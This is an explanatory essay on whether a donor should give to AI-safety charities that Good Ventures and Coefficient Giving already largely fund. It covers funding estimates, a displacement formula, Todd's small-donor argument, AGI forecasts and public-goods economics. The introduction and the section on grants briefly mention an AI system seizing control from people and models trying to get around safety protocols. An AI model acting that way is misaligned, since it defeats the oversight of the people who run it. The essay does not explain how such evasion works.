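# Whether to donate to existential-risk causes that a major funder already supports

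## The question and the funders behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an engineered pandemic that leaves no survivors and an AI system that permanently takes control away from people. Charities work on both dangers. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplies more than half of the money for work on existential risk from AI. It acts through an adviser called Coefficient Giving, which was named Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

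Smaller donors who think AI is the gravest danger would ordinarily give to AI charities. But if a foundation with billions of dollars already treats the cause as a priority, their gifts may change very little there, or may do more good in a field that no billionaire funds.

Suppose a donor who thinks AI risk is the most important cause has $10,000 to give in December 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, which works out to $10,000 every 76 seconds. That comparison is discouraging, but it doesn't settle whether to give, because $10,000 buys the same amount of a researcher's time whoever gives it. The size of the funder's budget matters only indirectly, through how the funder responds to the gift and how good the projects that still need money are.

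### What the money pays for

AI safety as a charitable cause covers research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The case for funding it through charity is a standard market-failure argument. Companies profit from making their models more capable, while much of the damage from a disaster would fall on others, so competing companies spend too little on safety. They also have little incentive to fund published safety research, because everyone benefits from it and hardly anyone can sell it.

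In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna divides Coefficient's AI safety work into finding out what the most advanced systems can do, developing technical and political safeguards, and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of each. Cybench is a set of tests that evaluators run on models before release to see how dangerous they would be in a cyberattack. Redwood Research designs safety protocols that are meant to work even when the model is trying to get around them. MATS pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. It had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

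### Good Ventures and its adviser

When Moskovitz and Tuna began to plan their giving, they partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that concentrates on global health, rather than hire staff for Good Ventures, which still has none. The joint project was named Open Philanthropy and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It stayed separate from the foundation so that it could one day advise other rich donors too. That ambition was the reason for its new name, Coefficient Giving, which it announced on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

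Good Ventures has the money, and Coefficient's staff find, investigate and recommend the grants. Tuna chairs Coefficient, and almost every grant the couple make starts as a Coefficient recommendation, according to Forbes India. Late in 2025, the magazine put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at roughly another $10 billion. A 2026 grant also involved GiveWell, which researched and recommended $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of it, using Good Ventures' money, and GiveWell added the other $64 million.

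For most purposes, a small donor can treat Good Ventures and its adviser, Coefficient, as one major funder. But Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund work that Coefficient would support, and over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from other donors.

### How much goes to AI safety

Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, the most in its history. In September 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Roughly half of that is a $1 billion allocation to the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient had planned to give those programmes $175 million. It announced the larger sum in July and called it a one-off surge.

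Subtracting the GiveWell allocation from the $2 billion leaves about $1 billion for all other causes, including AI, biosecurity, farm animals, scientific research and housing policy. But an informal 2026 estimate puts Coefficient's giving to AI safety alone at $1.2 billion, out of $1.6 billion from all philanthropists. Coefficient's own numbers do not quite fit the $2 billion total either. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Biosecurity had received a further $150 million or more. The expected AI spending, the biosecurity money and the GiveWell allocation add up to more than $2.15 billion, without counting farm animals, scientific research or housing policy.

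Some of the gap probably comes from how the money is counted. The AI figures are commitments, and several large grants are spread over years, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two for Redwood. The GiveWell money is an allocation, and part of it may go out after December. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects grants from all its donors together to approach or perhaps exceed $1 billion this year, which leaves little room for Coefficient's whole billion plus everyone else's money. But the $2 billion also looks too low. In the same interview, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation had already spent more than twice its 2025 total, with four months of the year left.

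The best estimate is that Coefficient will commit a little over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, somewhat under half of its total commitments, up from about a third in 2025. The share can change quickly. In March 2026, Berger was still warning that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* summarizes who gives what in the rest of the field. Its guesses for 2026 include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors), $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic.

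| Estimate | Coefficient to AI safety, 2025 | Coefficient to AI safety, 2026 | All funders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | not given |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | $400 million | $1 billion | about $1.8 billion (sum of its rows) |
| Informal estimate | not given | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

The field's funding can't be estimated more precisely than $1.6 to $1.8 billion, because the bulletin's rows overlap where some funders pass money through others, and its Longview figure is double the amount for the first half of the year. Coefficient provides between 55 and 75 per cent of the total. New wealth from the stock-market listing of Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, may in time reduce this heavy dependence on one funder.

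### The next dollar

The donor can't tell from these totals what another $10,000 would do. Smith asked Berger whether safety groups like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said that they clearly would not. That answer is about the counterfactual effect of philanthropy as a whole, the difference between what happens with the gifts and what would have happened without them. The counterfactual effect of one more gift to Redwood, on top of the more than $70 million that Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended for it, is much harder to judge.

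Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar. If a laboratory's first grant paid for its best researcher and its latest paid for its fifteenth-best, the laboratory's average record overstates the value of the next gift. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Room for more funding* states that estimates based on past averages are too high wherever returns diminish.

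GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* calculates a charity's room for more funding as the amount it could use productively over three years minus what it has or will probably get. A charity that could use $5 million and expects $4 million has room for $1 million. When one funder supplies most of an AI safety charity's budget, estimating its expected income largely means forecasting that funder's next decision. Earmarking a gift does not remove this problem, because the charity can spend the gift on the project the donor chose and move its other funds elsewhere. GiveWell therefore distinguishes a donation's official use from its actual effect.

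A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Coefficient Giving publishes one for global health and wellbeing, which it lowered from about 2,000x to about 1,000x in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In health terms, that is a year of healthy life for $100, so a programme that saves a healthy year for $80 would have failed in June but passes now. The bar also applies to long shots. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), the blogger Zvi quotes a Coefficient staff member who calculates that it would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing a US shipping law ten years early.

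In AI safety, nobody can measure how much a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe, so for risks of this kind Coefficient relies on intermediate goals, rankings and its staff's judgement. Its view that an AI safety project fell below the bar for funding is therefore an opinion, perhaps a very well-informed one, and donors have no figure to check it against.

### Three objections that sound alike

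"It's already funded" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

A major funder's support for a cause can mean that it would have paid anyway. If a donor gives a laboratory $10,000 and Coefficient then trims its next grant by $10,000, the laboratory has no more money than before. This is called displacement, and donors in this field say that the gift has been "funged". Levin (2024) disputes the fairly common belief that a gift to AI safety does nothing else. He wrote the piece, *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, while working on Open Philanthropy's AI policy team. Whether the belief is true depends on how much the funder cuts its grants and what it does with the money it saves, not on facts about the laboratory.

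It can also mean that the best opportunities are taken. In this case no funder cuts its grant, so the laboratory does have $10,000 more, but it has already hired the people it most wanted, and the extra money pays for something less valuable. This is diminishing returns, and the relevant evidence is about whom charities and projects would hire next and how much they would lose without those hires.

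In *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, Todd (2021) considers a $1,000 gift to CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy supported. Either CHAI's budget grows by $1,000, or Open Philanthropy gives CHAI $1,000 less and spends the money on something comparable. Todd argues that in both cases the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy.

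A commenter under the post objected that once a research group has hired everyone worth hiring, the next candidate may be far worse, and that a funder that has already backed everything it likes may leave the freed money unspent. Someone replied that returns fall gradually across a whole field even if one organisation hits a limit. The commenter accepted this for global health but not for fields that spend mostly on salaries. Events since 2021 partly support the reply. Coefficient's AI safety commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, and it now says its main constraint is staff time, not a shortage of promising projects. This suggests that freed money would not go unspent, but it does not show that the latest hundred million dollars did as much good as the first.

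The remaining objection is that AI safety already has its share of the total funding. Simnegar (2024), in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, illustrates this with an investment example. Alice and nine others each manage $1 million of a common fund and will split the result equally. Alice wants the whole fund to be 70 per cent stocks and 30 per cent bonds. The other nine buy only stocks, so Alice should put her entire million into bonds, even though she would hold mostly stocks if she ran the whole fund. Simnegar concludes that a donor should likewise give to whichever cause the large funders most neglect in the donor's own judgment, even if the donor ranks another cause higher.

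This argument depends on how the donor thinks money should be divided between causes and on whose money is counted. It would be unaffected even if the donor with $10,000 could prove that Coefficient will not cut its grant and that the laboratory has a superb candidate waiting. AI safety takes nearly half of Coefficient's budget in 2026, but that looks small compared with philanthropy as a whole. Coefficient estimated that climate work received about 20 times as much in 2023 as AI safety did in 2024.

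So each objection needs its own answer, and the displacement and allocation objections partly weaken each other. Suppose Coefficient cuts its grant by the full $10,000. If it spends the savings on a different AI safety project, AI safety still gains $10,000, and the donor was wrong only about which project would benefit. If it spends the savings on bed nets, the gift adds nothing to AI safety's total funding, so a donor who feared that AI safety already had too much money hasn't made that problem worse.

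## Calculating what a gift changes when the major funder reacts

Displacement can also be partial. If the donor gives an AI safety laboratory $10,000 and Coefficient cuts its next grant to the laboratory by $5,000, the laboratory gains $5,000 and Coefficient has $5,000 to spend on something else. A donor who counts only the laboratory's gain will underestimate the gift's effect.

### The formula

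The calculation needs four quantities. The displacement rate, r, is the amount the major funder cuts from its own grant for each dollar donated. The good a dollar does at the charity is c, and the good a dollar does in the funder's marginal grant (the one it would make with slightly more money) is f. The chance that the funder spends the freed money in time to matter is p.

Of each dollar given, the charity gains 1 − r, which does (1 − r)·c of good. The funder keeps the remaining r. With probability p it puts that money into its marginal grant, which adds r·p·f. So:

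value per dollar = (1 − r)·c + r·p·f

The donor has to estimate c and f by their own values, not the funder's. The unit is arbitrary, so the donor can set c = 1, which makes every result a fraction of what the gift would achieve if nobody reacted to it. The value of r can be an average over the funder's possible reactions. For example, an even chance that Coefficient cuts its grant by the full amount of the gift or leaves it unchanged has the same expected value as a certain cut of half the gift. If a second funder also reacts, the calculation needs a separate r, p and f for that funder.

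A donor might think that a dollar of Coefficient's marginal grant does 60 per cent as much good as a dollar at the laboratory, and that a dollar to the best charity in another cause, which no major funder supports, does 50 per cent as much. These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Funder's reaction | Value if p = 1 | Value if p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a dollar more for each dollar donated (r = −1) | 1.40 | 1.61 |
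| Does not react (r = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cuts its grant by half the gift (r = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cuts its grant by the whole gift (r = 1) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Alternative cause | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When p = 1, the gift is worth 0.6 even if it is fully displaced, which is more than the alternative. Between r = 0 and r = 1, its value is a weighted average of 1 and 0.6, so it can't fall below 0.6. In this case, the laboratory is the better choice however Coefficient reacts.

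The funder's reaction can change the decision once p·f falls below a, the value of the alternative. With p = 0.65, a fully displaced gift of $10,000 does as much good as an undisplaced gift of $3,900, while $10,000 given to the alternative does as much as an undisplaced gift of $5,000. The break-even displacement rate is (c − a) / (c − p·f), which here is 0.5 / 0.61, or about 0.82. The decision can depend as much on p, the chance of timely spending, as on the displacement rate. Under full displacement, the alternative does more good whenever p is below 0.83.

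GiveWell does this kind of calculation for real grants. *The fungibility question* applies it to a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs in the rainy season. GiveWell estimated a 20 per cent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not, and a 65 per cent chance in Togo. It also estimated that one of those funders, the Global Fund, would do only 14 per cent as much good with the money elsewhere as the programme would. Treating the two probabilities as r, with p = 1, gives a value per dollar of about 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. This difference is one important reason GiveWell rated the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and only 11 times in Togo.

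When a reader asked whether figures like the 20 per cent were arbitrary, a GiveWell staff member conceded that they are necessarily subjective guesses. Donors to AI safety have less research to rely on than GiveWell, whose researchers spend more than 50,000 hours a year on such questions, so they should be suspicious of any precise value of r. They also shouldn't reuse the 14 per cent, which is low because GiveWell thinks the Global Fund's other options are much worse than this programme. Coefficient tries to choose its grants by value per dollar, so its marginal AI grant ought to be much closer to c.

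### When the funder gives more

A negative r means the gift draws extra money from the funder. At r = −1, the funder adds a dollar for every dollar given, as in a true match, and the charity receives two dollars. The net value is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 rather than 2, because the funder's dollar would otherwise have gone to its marginal grant, where it would have done 0.6 times as much good.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) makes the same correction in an imaginary case. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 on distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives elsewhere, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. The formula gives the same answer: each dollar spent on the programme saves 0.1 lives and each government dollar spent elsewhere saves 0.05, so each dollar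 from the charity saves 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives. Dividing the charity's $5,000 by all 1,000 lives would give $5 a life, but that ignores the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway. Dividing the combined $10,000 by 1,000 would give $10 a life, but that assumes the government's money would have saved as many lives per dollar elsewhere as it did in the programme.

Matches are more valuable when the funder would have been slow to use the money. In the table, the value of a matched gift rises from 1.4 to 1.61 as p falls to 0.65, because the funder's matching dollar might otherwise have stayed in an endowment until it was too late to help.

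### Where the freed money goes

The value of f depends on how Coefficient budgets. If it sets aside a fixed sum for AI safety, freed money stays in the cause and f stays at 0.6. If all causes share one budget, the freed money may go to malaria nets or better conditions for hens. In that case, f falls to 0.2 for a donor who values a dollar spent on those at 0.2, and the alternative cause is the better choice once r exceeds 0.625, even with p = 1.

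Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, an older statement of policy, describes something close to separate budgets. The foundation's money would be divided into "worldview" buckets, each imagined as a different person with different values. The group of buckets that gives very high weight to the long-term future would probably receive at least half the money. Each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant now or save the money. Under this scheme, money freed from an AI safety grant would stay in the long-term group, though it might go to pandemic preparedness.

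In March 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and sometimes across them, but that it still made some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews and funds. In July, it wrote of spending down a "fixed pot" of global health and wellbeing money faster. These statements suggest that it has separate budgets, whose sizes its leadership revises from time to time. Most money freed within AI safety probably stays there, but if AI charities as a group attract many other donors, the leadership may favour a different cause when it next revises the budgets.

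A donor can allow for this with a weighted average. If 80 per cent of the freed money stays in AI safety at 0.6 and 20 per cent goes to health at 0.2, f is 0.52. With full displacement (p = 1), the laboratory would then be only just ahead of the alternative.

### Todd's case for small donors and a reply

Todd argued in 2021 that a small gift does about as much good as the large funder's last dollar, however the funder reacts. His argument is a special case of the formula, with p = 1 and f = c. The value per dollar is then (1 − r)·c + r·c, which equals c for any r.

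f and c are likely to be close, because a funder that wants to do as much good as possible moves money from weaker grants to stronger ones until the last dollar achieves about the same in each. If another dollar at CHAI were much better than another dollar elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would have given CHAI more. A donor who sets f at 0.6 therefore either disagrees with the funder or thinks that something other than value per dollar limits the funder's grant to that charity.

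Todd was writing for people who had heard that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had roughly $50 billion in backing, and who doubted that their own money still mattered. He cited estimates that, as large donors gave more, GiveWell's marginal grant in global health might fall from about 10 times the value of cash transfers to about 7 times. After that 30 per cent drop, the grant would still be a very good use of money.

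A critic soon answered with a "red team" post, written to find flaws in Todd's position. The critic asked why anyone should trust a project that Open Philanthropy had not funded, or add money to one that it had. If a gift to a bed-net charity only displaces another funder's money, the critic argued, it buys no extra nets and is in effect a gift to GiveWell, or even to Moskovitz.

The critic accepted that this would still do good if the funder spent a fixed sum each year, because the funder would pass the freed money to the next-best project. But the funder might instead support everything above a fixed bar, or every excellent project that its staff had time to assess. A freed dollar would then buy nothing new, because the funder was not short of money. The critic thought staff time was the most plausible limit. Todd himself had estimated that the movement was giving away only about 1 per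 cent of its available capital a year. The critic was arguing, in effect, that p in the formula is close to zero.

Todd replied that funders set the bar according to how much good they expect their final dollar to do, so when more money arrives they eventually lower the bar and spend the extra. He illustrated this with donors who have $10 billion for reducing existential risk. The first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. The donors' $10 billion therefore achieves 190 units per dollar on average. If small donors add $1 million, it does 100 units per dollar, which is well below the average but the same as the large donors' last dollar. The return would fall much further only with a far larger addition, such as another $10 billion, which would average 19 units per dollar.

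Coefficient's record since then supports Todd on the bar, which has changed with the money the funder has or expects. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that its bar for global health and wellbeing rose to about 2,100x in 2023, partly because its assets had declined. The bar fell to about 2,000x at the end of 2025, after Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly half. The cut to 1,000x followed in July, once the funder expected much more money to come. Capital is also less idle than it was in 2021. If Coefficient gives away $2 billion in 2026, that will be a little under a tenth of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India attributed to Moskovitz and the foundation together.

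The critic's point about staff time is harder to dismiss. Staff time is still Coefficient Giving's main constraint, so a freed dollar may stay in the endowment until somebody has time to assign it. But Coefficient can spend more without many more staff by making larger grants. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026 alone, and it has been encouraging its strongest grantees to submit bigger budgets. Adding a dollar to a grant that somebody is already assessing takes almost no extra work. So p is probably well above zero, though the money may arrive late.

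Todd's account of spending over time shows how late displaced money can reach charities. Suppose a very rich donor plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors together give $1 billion in the first year. If opportunities are equally good every year, the rich donor should give $100 million in the first year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. The rich donor therefore gives $900 million less than planned in the first year, a displacement rate of 0.9, and that money reaches charities at $100 million a year over the next nine years.

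One commenter on the critic's post saw no great harm in this, because the small donor would be saving for the future through the foundation. The critic answered that the donor would need to be confident that Moskovitz will give the money away and that the foundation will keep values the donor shares. Another commenter thought waiting made little sense for existential risk in particular, because if somebody builds a dangerously capable AI before the money is spent, it will be too late to influence the outcome.

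### Money that the funder never spends

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* estimates p from this last worry. It assumes that a funder's money has no use once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In the post's simple model, a donor chooses between charity A and a somewhat less effective charity B. The large funder makes sure that A gets all it can use this year. A dollar given to A therefore leaves the funder with an extra dollar for later, which it will spend only on projects as good as A. In the formula's terms, r = 1 and f = c. The funder spends the same share, s, of its starting capital each year until it runs out. If AGI arrives after t years, the share of the freed dollar spent by then, p, equals s·t, up to a maximum of 1. If the funder spends 5 per cent a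 year and AGI is ten years away, p is 0.5.

The author applied the model to Open Philanthropy's global health money, for which the funder had published a bar and a spending target. In July 2022 the target was to spend 8 to 10 per cent of the relevant assets each year. The author guessed that spending had been nearer 2 to 5 per cent, and gave the funder about a 20 per cent chance of meeting its target. The AGI dates came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where forecasters then put the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2039.

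With those inputs, a gift to GiveWell's top charities does about 55 per cent of the good the donor first expected. With shorter timelines (a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2030), the figure falls to about 35 per cent. In the running example, p = 0.35 would make a fully displaced gift to the laboratory worth 0.21, and the alternative cause would be the better choice if r exceeded about 0.63.

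The post's practical advice is to give to programmes slightly below the large funder's bar. GiveWell's recommendations were then about 7 to 8 times as good as cash transfers. If a fully displaced gift keeps only 55 per cent of that, it is worth about 4 times cash. A programme worth 5 to 7 times cash, which the large funder would not support, is then the better choice even though it is less effective.

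The author thought the effect was real but probably smaller than the model's estimate. A commenter pointed out that the model assumes the whole world changes the moment AGI arrives. A reply extended the model to allow a slow transition, in which the funder still has time to spend its remaining money on somewhat less effective projects. That raised the value of the gift by about 5 percentage points.

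The fixed spending rate is a bigger weakness, because a funder that expects AGI soon can spend faster. Coefficient has started to do this. It said it allocated $1 billion to GiveWell primarily because it expected to have more money in future, and secondarily because of rapid AI progress. It has reacted more strongly in AI safety, where one of its teams now works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

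### Newer forecasts and the value of p

AGI forecasts have moved much earlier since the author chose those dates. By July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, compared with 2039 in the original calculation. The post's short timeline is now close to the site's central forecast, and several of the years in which the funder could have spent the money have passed.

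Some forecasters expect much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them still gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because of an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI itself.

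The LEAP panel, a group of experts and practised forecasters, gave a far later date in its spring 2026 survey, with a median of 2050 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Some of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, whereas an automated AI researcher needs to excel in only one field. The panel's date also deserves less weight because similar forecasts have recently underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

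For the donor with $10,000, the newer dates matter only if the freed money returns to the endowment. If Coefficient spends a little under a tenth of its funder's assets each year, it will have spent less than a tenth of a freed dollar by the end of 2027 and just over a third by November 2030. If the dollar stays in the AI safety budget and goes into one of the next year's grants, p is close to 1 except on the very shortest timelines. Coefficient hasn't published anything that settles which of these happens. Giving them equal weight and using the 2030 date makes p a little under 0.7, close to the 0.65 in the table.

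Delay can make money less valuable even when it arrives in time. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money received today is worth more to them than money received in two years. A donor who agrees should lower f for any money likely to be delayed. Without that adjustment, and with p at about 0.65, the laboratory remains the better choice unless Coefficient would cut its grant by more than about four-fifths of the gift.

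## Why donors with the same aims wait for each other

Displacement gives donors who like the same charity a reason to hide their plans from each other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to give a charity the full fixed sum it can use. If Alice learns that Bob will give, she does best to give nothing and spend her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob. So neither wants to be honest, and each tries to wait until the other has given.

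Two donors with the same aims have a reason to wait for each other to fund a charity only if they disagree about something. If they ranked all charities the same way, neither would care who paid for the first one, because the other's money would go to the next charity on the same list. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives a minimal example, in which two funders agree that project A is best but have different second choices. If one waits and the other pays for A, the one who waited can fund their own second choice. The same piece also mentions another kind of waiting, in which funders defer to each other and a good project gets nothing because each suspects that the others know something bad about it.

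GiveWell's ideal solution was for Alice and Bob to tell each other the truth and pay half each. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, thought this was ideal only if each trusted their own judgement more than the other's. Otherwise, she suggested, one of them could fill the funding gap and they could decide together where to give the rest of the money, though she said this requires similar values.

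GiveWell faced this problem in practice that winter, when Good Ventures was about to give GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of December, it could have topped up each charity to exactly the total GiveWell wanted. Someone who had given $1,000 to one charity would then have shifted $1,000 of Good Ventures' money to the others, and would in effect have supported GiveWell's overall allocation, whichever charity they picked. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the giving season started.

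A donor told GiveWell privately about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and SCI would have received about $6.3 million (a displacement rate of 1). If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, SCI would have received about $7.3 million (a rate of 0). GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, a rate of 0.5, to avoid teaching donors to keep their plans secret.

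### The standard model

Economists study this problem as private giving to a public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. In a simple version, two donors each divide their wealth between a gift to the cause and an amount x that they keep for other uses (for a foundation, these include its other causes). G is the total the cause receives from both. Each donor tries to maximise ln(x) + ln(G). The logarithms mean that each extra dollar, in either use, is worth less than the one before.

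If a donor keeps x and the cause receives G in total, another dollar is worth 1/x to the donor if kept and 1/G if given. A donor therefore gives until x equals G. If both donors give, each keeps as much as the cause receives, so their combined wealth is 3G. With wealth of 12 each, G is 8, and each donor keeps 8 and gives 4.

Both would be happier if each gave 6, since they would keep 6 and the cause would have 12. (The sum of the logarithms rises from 4.16 to 4.28.) But once Bob is giving 6, Alice does best by cutting her gift to 3. Bob has the same reason to cut his, so they end up back at 4 each.

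| Wealth of the two donors | Their gifts | Total for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| 10 and 14 | 2 and 6 | 8 |
| 3 and 21 | 0 and 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 and 21, but the small donor gives 1 anyway | 1 and 10 | 11 |

Moving 2 units of wealth from one donor to the other changes how much each gives but leaves the total at 8. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on the use of logarithms. What each donor keeps depends on the total the cause receives, not on the donor's own income, so when Warr added up all the budgets, only the sum of incomes remained. The result holds even if some donors are much keener to give than others.

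This result requires that everyone whose income changes is already giving, and that nobody loses more than they had been giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended the analysis to larger shifts of wealth, which change who gives and therefore the total given. In the example, this happens when the poorer donor has less than 8. A donor with 3 values keeping another dollar at 1/3 and giving it to the cause at less than 1/10, so they give nothing and the richer donor pays for everything.

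Underfunding gets much worse as the number of donors grows. If 99 donors have 12 each, they each give only 0.12, and the cause receives 11.88. If they each gave 6, the cause would receive 594, and they would all be better off.

### How much a funder cuts

The donor with $10,000 isn't taking it from Good Ventures, so in this model the large donor offsets only part of the gift. In the last row of the table, the small donor gives 1, the large donor cuts its gift by 0.5, and the cause gains 0.5. The model is often cited for the stronger claim that outside money crowds out private gifts completely, but that result depends on the money coming from the donors themselves. The lecture notes *Public Goods* (2017) explain that if a government taxes donors and gives the money to their cause, the donors cut their gifts by the same amount and the cause gains nothing.

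The general rule follows from how Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) describe a donor's choice in their review of this literature, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. They write the total that a donor wants the cause to receive as a function of one sum, the donor's own wealth plus everyone else's gifts. A funder that was going to pay for something anyway therefore benefits as much when someone else pays a dollar of the bill as when it gains a dollar itself.

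Let a be the share of an extra dollar of wealth that the funder would put into the good in question. When somebody else gives a dollar, the funder acts as if it were a dollar richer and wants the total to rise by a. The total has already risen by a whole dollar, so the funder takes back the difference:

r = 1 − a

In the table, the large donor would put half of any extra wealth into the cause, so a and r are both 0.5. The rule applies only while the large donor has a grant it can cut. Displacement is greater with more than one large donor, because each of them reacts. Two large donors with these preferences would together cut their own giving by two-thirds of a small donor's gift.

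The value of r, the share of a donation that the funder offsets by giving less itself, depends on how narrowly one defines the good. Coefficient grants Redwood roughly $35 million a year, which is under 2 per cent of its giving. If it divided an extra dollar in the same way, Redwood would get less than 2 cents, so r for Redwood would be about 0.98. AI safety as a whole gets somewhat under half of Coefficient's money, so r for the cause would be a little over 0.5. It would be lower still if Coefficient keeps a separate budget for AI safety. If that budget were completely fixed, r would be zero for the cause and close to 1 for Redwood.

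Defining the good as this year's spending also lowers *a*. Todd's rich donor spread spending evenly over ten years, so *a* was 0.1 in the first year, which made *r* 0.9.

If Coefficient behaved exactly like the funder in the model, the small donor's choice between two charities that Coefficient supports would make no difference. Suppose the donor gives $10,000, and Coefficient can cut its grant to either charity by that much. Coefficient's wealth plus the gift comes to the same sum whichever charity the donor picks, so Coefficient would adjust its grants to leave each charity with the same total either way. The donor would in effect have given the $10,000 to Coefficient, which is what GiveWell wanted to prevent in 2014.

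The same thing can happen between causes. Warr warned that his proof did not extend directly to several public goods, but later work described by Faias and colleagues found that the result holds if some donors link the goods by giving to more than one. For example, one donor might give only to AI safety, another only to malaria nets, and a foundation to both. If $10,000 of wealth passes from the AI donor to the malaria donor, AI safety loses $10,000 in gifts and malaria nets gain $10,000. The foundation then moves $10,000 of its own from malaria nets to AI safety, so both causes have the same funding as before. If the foundation kept separate budgets for the two causes, it would not make this shift.

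A displacement rate of 0.98 is above the running example's break-even rate of about 0.82, so the donor would do better to give to the alternative cause. The credibility of a figure like 0.98 depends on how closely Coefficient resembles the funder in the model.

### Where the model fits badly

In the model, the funder knows what everyone else is giving, but Coefficient's grantmakers may never notice a $10,000 gift to a laboratory that spends tens of millions. GiveWell similarly said in 2014 that a gift would affect Good Ventures' grant the following year only roughly and indirectly, partly because it aimed for round numbers.

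Rounding gives less protection than it seems to, though. If a funder rounds its grants to the nearest $1 million, a $10,000 gift has about a 1 in 100 chance of reducing the grant by $1 million, so the average cut is still $10,000. Unlike rounding, the funder's ignorance of the gift can lower r, but not reliably. In a version of the model where donors do not know each other's circumstances, Barbieri and Malueg found that crowding out could be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

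A funder can also adjust its grants to the gifts it expects others to make. GiveWell's recommendations to Good Ventures in 2014 took into account what it expected individuals to give. Under that arrangement, the foundation has already reduced its grant by the time an individual decides whether to donate. Someone who then doesn't donate because "Good Ventures will cover it" leaves the charity short, while someone who donates raises the charity's income by the full amount of the gift.

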